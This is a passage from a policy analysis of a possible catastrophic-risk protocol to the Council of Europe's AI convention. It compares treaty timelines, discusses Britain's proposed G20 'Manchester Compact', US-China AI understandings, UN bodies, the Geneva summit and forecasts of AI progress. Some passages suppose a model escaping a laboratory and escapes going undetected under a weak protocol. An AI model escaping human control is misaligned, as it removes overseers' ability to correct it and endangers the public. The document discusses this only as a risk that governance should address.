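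A new treaty could avoid the convention's main limits by covering military models, admitting China on the same terms as everyone else and creating its own inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention did the equivalent for chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as government sites, and the United States, Russia and China are all members. But governments negotiated for more than a decade before that treaty opened for signature in January 1993, and it took effect only in April 1997.

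Treaties can be much quicker when the main powers stay out. In October 1996 Canada challenged other governments to agree a ban on anti-personnel landmines within about a year. Governments signed the treaty in December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. A frontier AI treaty begun in January 2027 on the same schedule would take effect in June 2029. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, but their absence would matter more for an AI treaty. Clearing a country's minefields protects its people even if other countries don't join, whereas a country that restrains its own AI companies is still exposed to models built elsewhere.

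### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, after the Miami summit in December 2026. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
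- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first three guardrails come close to what a catastrophic-risk protocol would need. Burnham presented them to a committee of MPs on 30 November and suggested that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. That would give outsiders far more access than anything in the convention. But Burnham called the guardrails the start of a conversation, and nobody has drafted the compact yet.

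Leaders would have until the Manchester G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, describes agreement on technical standards as Britain's first task. It lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

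The G20 also cannot compel anyone. In September an American official said that Washington would press members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026) argues in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the wording G20 members agree still matters, because governments cite it when they act at home. That wording could also work against Britain, because if leaders in Miami endorse a sentence against new AI bodies, Burnham's officials would have to negotiate around it for a year.

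President Trump has since gone further. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules might accept a standard that American officials enforce themselves.

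If the G20 cannot reach consensus, Burnham could still gather willing countries, as the headline in Enikos suggests. The compact would then lose its main advantage over a protocol, the presence of the United States and China, and would still not be binding.

Britain's choice of forum affects the convention too. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If applying the convention to private companies requires new legislation, British ministers may therefore wait for the G20 before introducing it.

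### A G20 summit that led to a protocol

The compact and the protocol need not compete. In April 2009, at an earlier G20 summit in London, leaders called for an end to bank secrecy in tax matters. The Council of Europe and the OECD responded by drafting a protocol that updated their joint 1988 treaty on tax co-operation and opened it to countries outside both organisations. The protocol opened for signature in May 2010, less than 14 months after the summit, and entered into force in June 2011. China signed the amended treaty in 2013 and later ratified it.

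If a catastrophic-risk protocol followed the Manchester summit at the same pace, it would open for signature in January 2029 and take effect a year later. The dates also suit the Council of Europe's calendar, because CDNET's current mandate ends a month after the summit.

The tax protocol had advantages that an AI protocol would lack. Its parent treaty had been in force since 1995, an agreed standard for exchanging tax information already existed, and finance ministries stood to collect more money. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it. Still, the protocol shows that China will join a treaty that originated in the Council of Europe if the subject is practical and the G20 supports it.

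### What Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes relations as of July, but the two governments have since made some progress bilaterally. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. On the day of Trump's speech against regulation, he and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

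The American treasury secretary said the leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). A Council of Europe protocol could hardly cover that subject.

These are political understandings between rivals, and the United States tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. But China's absence would weaken a protocol's incident channel more than any other part of it. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could warn Washington within hours, while Norway would hear of it only if somebody passed the warning on. A protocol's own contact network would therefore be more useful if one of its members could receive such warnings from Washington.

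### The United Nations

The UN's current mandate on AI comes from a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, which created two bodies. A scientific panel of 40 experts reviews the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks and reports once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss the subject. The resolution covers only non-military AI, and the panel's role is to inform policy without prescribing it. Neither body can write binding rules, inspect a company or order anyone to stop.

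The UN's advantage is its membership. The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), whereas the convention has 21 signatories. The UN panel could also help a protocol indirectly. If it found that loss of control was a real danger, governments would find it harder to call the risk unforeseeable.

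### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government's two priorities for it are AI as a source of innovation and social progress, and the trustworthy development and use of AI. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the cost at nearly six million Swiss francs and reports that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations.

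Like its predecessors, the summit can produce declarations but not binding rules. Loss of control is also not an obvious priority for the hosts. When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke on behalf of about 40 countries at the Global Dialogue, the threats he mentioned were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

The Geneva summit is a good place to announce ratifications of the convention. As part of the preparations for the summit, the Council of Europe held its anniversary conference in Zurich in September, where the subjects included Switzerland's path to ratification. Supporters of a protocol could also use the summit to ask for a feasibility study, five months before leaders meet in Manchester.

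### What the convention offers a protocol

A protocol's drafters would start with a finished treaty, a secretariat in Strasbourg and an agreed definition of AI. The definition closely follows the OECD's, and the one in the EU's AI Act is similar, so governments would not have to argue about it again. But it covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, including spam filters. Negotiators would still have to agree which models are dangerous enough to regulate.

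The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified the convention, so they could join a protocol without deciding anything further about the convention itself. But neither has any duties until the convention enters into force.

The exclusion of national defence and the absence of China matter more than the wait for the convention. The exclusion is permanent for practical purposes, and a separate accession rule could only partly solve the problem of China's absence.

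A stand-alone treaty would not inherit those last two problems. But it would reopen every question that the convention's negotiators took two years to settle, including how to treat private companies, and the new answers might be no better. The protocol is the safer choice for a group of mostly European states that wants modest duties soon. If the United States and China ever wanted mutual inspections, they would have little reason to negotiate them through the Council of Europe.

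### Could a protocol hold back the convention?

A government undecided about the convention might fear that other states would press it to accept the safety protocol next. Its lawyers might also advise it to wait for the protocol's text. The convention could then lose ratifications it badly needs, and people harmed by biased or intrusive AI systems would wait longer for its protections.

A dispute over one subject can keep states out of a whole treaty. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which opened for signature in 1982, included rules on deep seabed mining that the United States and other industrial countries rejected. Most of those countries stayed out until governments revised the rules in 1994, and the convention took effect only that November. But the mining rules were part of the convention itself, so no state could accept the rest without them.

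An optional protocol avoids that problem, and the ozone treaties suggest that it need not slow ratification of the parent convention. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few firm duties. Governments adopted the much more demanding Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a year before the convention took effect, and every UN member state has since ratified both. About ten more states joined the Council of Europe's own cybercrime treaty between 2017 and 2021, while its members were negotiating a protocol on electronic evidence. Neither case proves that a protocol on AI would be harmless, because the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 gave governments an urgent reason to ratify and the cybercrime treaty was already well established.

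The worry that a protocol would draw attention away from existing harms is harder to dismiss. Most of what the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked for in June concerns such harms, including discrimination against women and the lack of redress for victims. CDNET has one small programme for all of this. If the same officials spent two years negotiating capability thresholds, their other work would probably suffer.

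A separate drafting committee with its own budget would help. Some duties would serve both purposes. For example, a regulator with the right to examine a company's test records could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. But if governments refused to pay for a second committee, the critics would have a good case for finishing the existing work first.

### Could a weak protocol do harm?

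If governments agreed a protocol under which developers only had to publish a safety policy, ministers could tell their parliaments that they had dealt with loss of control. Anyone who then proposed real tests would be told that a treaty on the subject already existed.

Governments have opposed a weak protocol before for fear that it would make what it left legal look acceptable. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would have banned only cluster bombs made before 1980. The proposal failed after some 50 states opposed it, largely because many of them had already accepted a full ban in a separate treaty and thought the weaker text would make newer cluster bombs look legitimate.

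But weak agreements are sometimes followed by stronger ones. In May 1996 members of the same weapons convention adopted a protocol that restricted landmines without banning them. Campaigners and several governments thought it so inadequate that they worked outside the convention on a full ban, which was ready for signature 19 months later. The Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Its parties agreed in 1990 to phase them out completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward.

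The Montreal Protocol let its parties tighten existing controls without a new round of ratifications, and scientists reported regularly on whether the controls were enough. An AI protocol could copy both features. It could also require a review after two years and state in its preamble that its duties are a minimum.

Complacency is more dangerous with AI than with landmines. Campaigners against mines could show the public thousands of victims whenever a government said the existing rules were working. If a weak AI protocol left escapes undetected, there might be no victims to show until it was too late. The Manchester Compact carries the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because leaders can announce a political text without changing any law.

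### Is there enough time?

Forecasts of AI progress differ by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The forecasters who wrote it all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

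| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Geneva AI summit | June 2027 |
| AI that can replace the best AI researchers (AI Futures Project) | Probably 2027 |
| Manchester G20 summit | November 2027 |
| Better-than-expert AI after an intelligence explosion (Erdil) | About a 20% chance before 2029 |
| Landmine-style treaty in force, if talks began in January 2027 | June 2029 |
| Protocol in force at the pace of the tax protocol | January 2030 |
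| Protocol in force after drafting from 2028 and a typical wait | 2032 or 2033 |
| Full automation (Erdil's median) | 2040 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, no treaty in the table would take effect in time. Governments would have to rely on what they can do in 2027 through national law, the channel between Washington and Beijing, and whatever leaders can agree in Geneva and Manchester. If Erdil's median is right, a protocol that took effect in 2033 would operate for about seven years before full automation, long enough for its parties to revise the tests more than once.

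The forecasts predict what AI will be able to do, not whether it will cause a disaster. An AI system that can do a researcher's job may still be under human control, and a treaty adopted after that point could still govern the more capable systems that followed. But the danger may grow quickly. In a letter that Burnham read to MPs, the AI Security Institute said that companies already use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. According to the transcript published by Byrne, the institute also believes, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

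Provisional application, which the data protection protocol allows, would shorten the wait considerably. If CDNET began drafting in January 2028 and took as long as the drafting of the cloning ban did, willing states could start applying an AI protocol provisionally at the end of that year. That would still be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, and some constitutions would not allow provisional application without a vote in parliament. But governments could agree to start incident warnings and basic security measures even earlier, because they can contact one another without a treaty.
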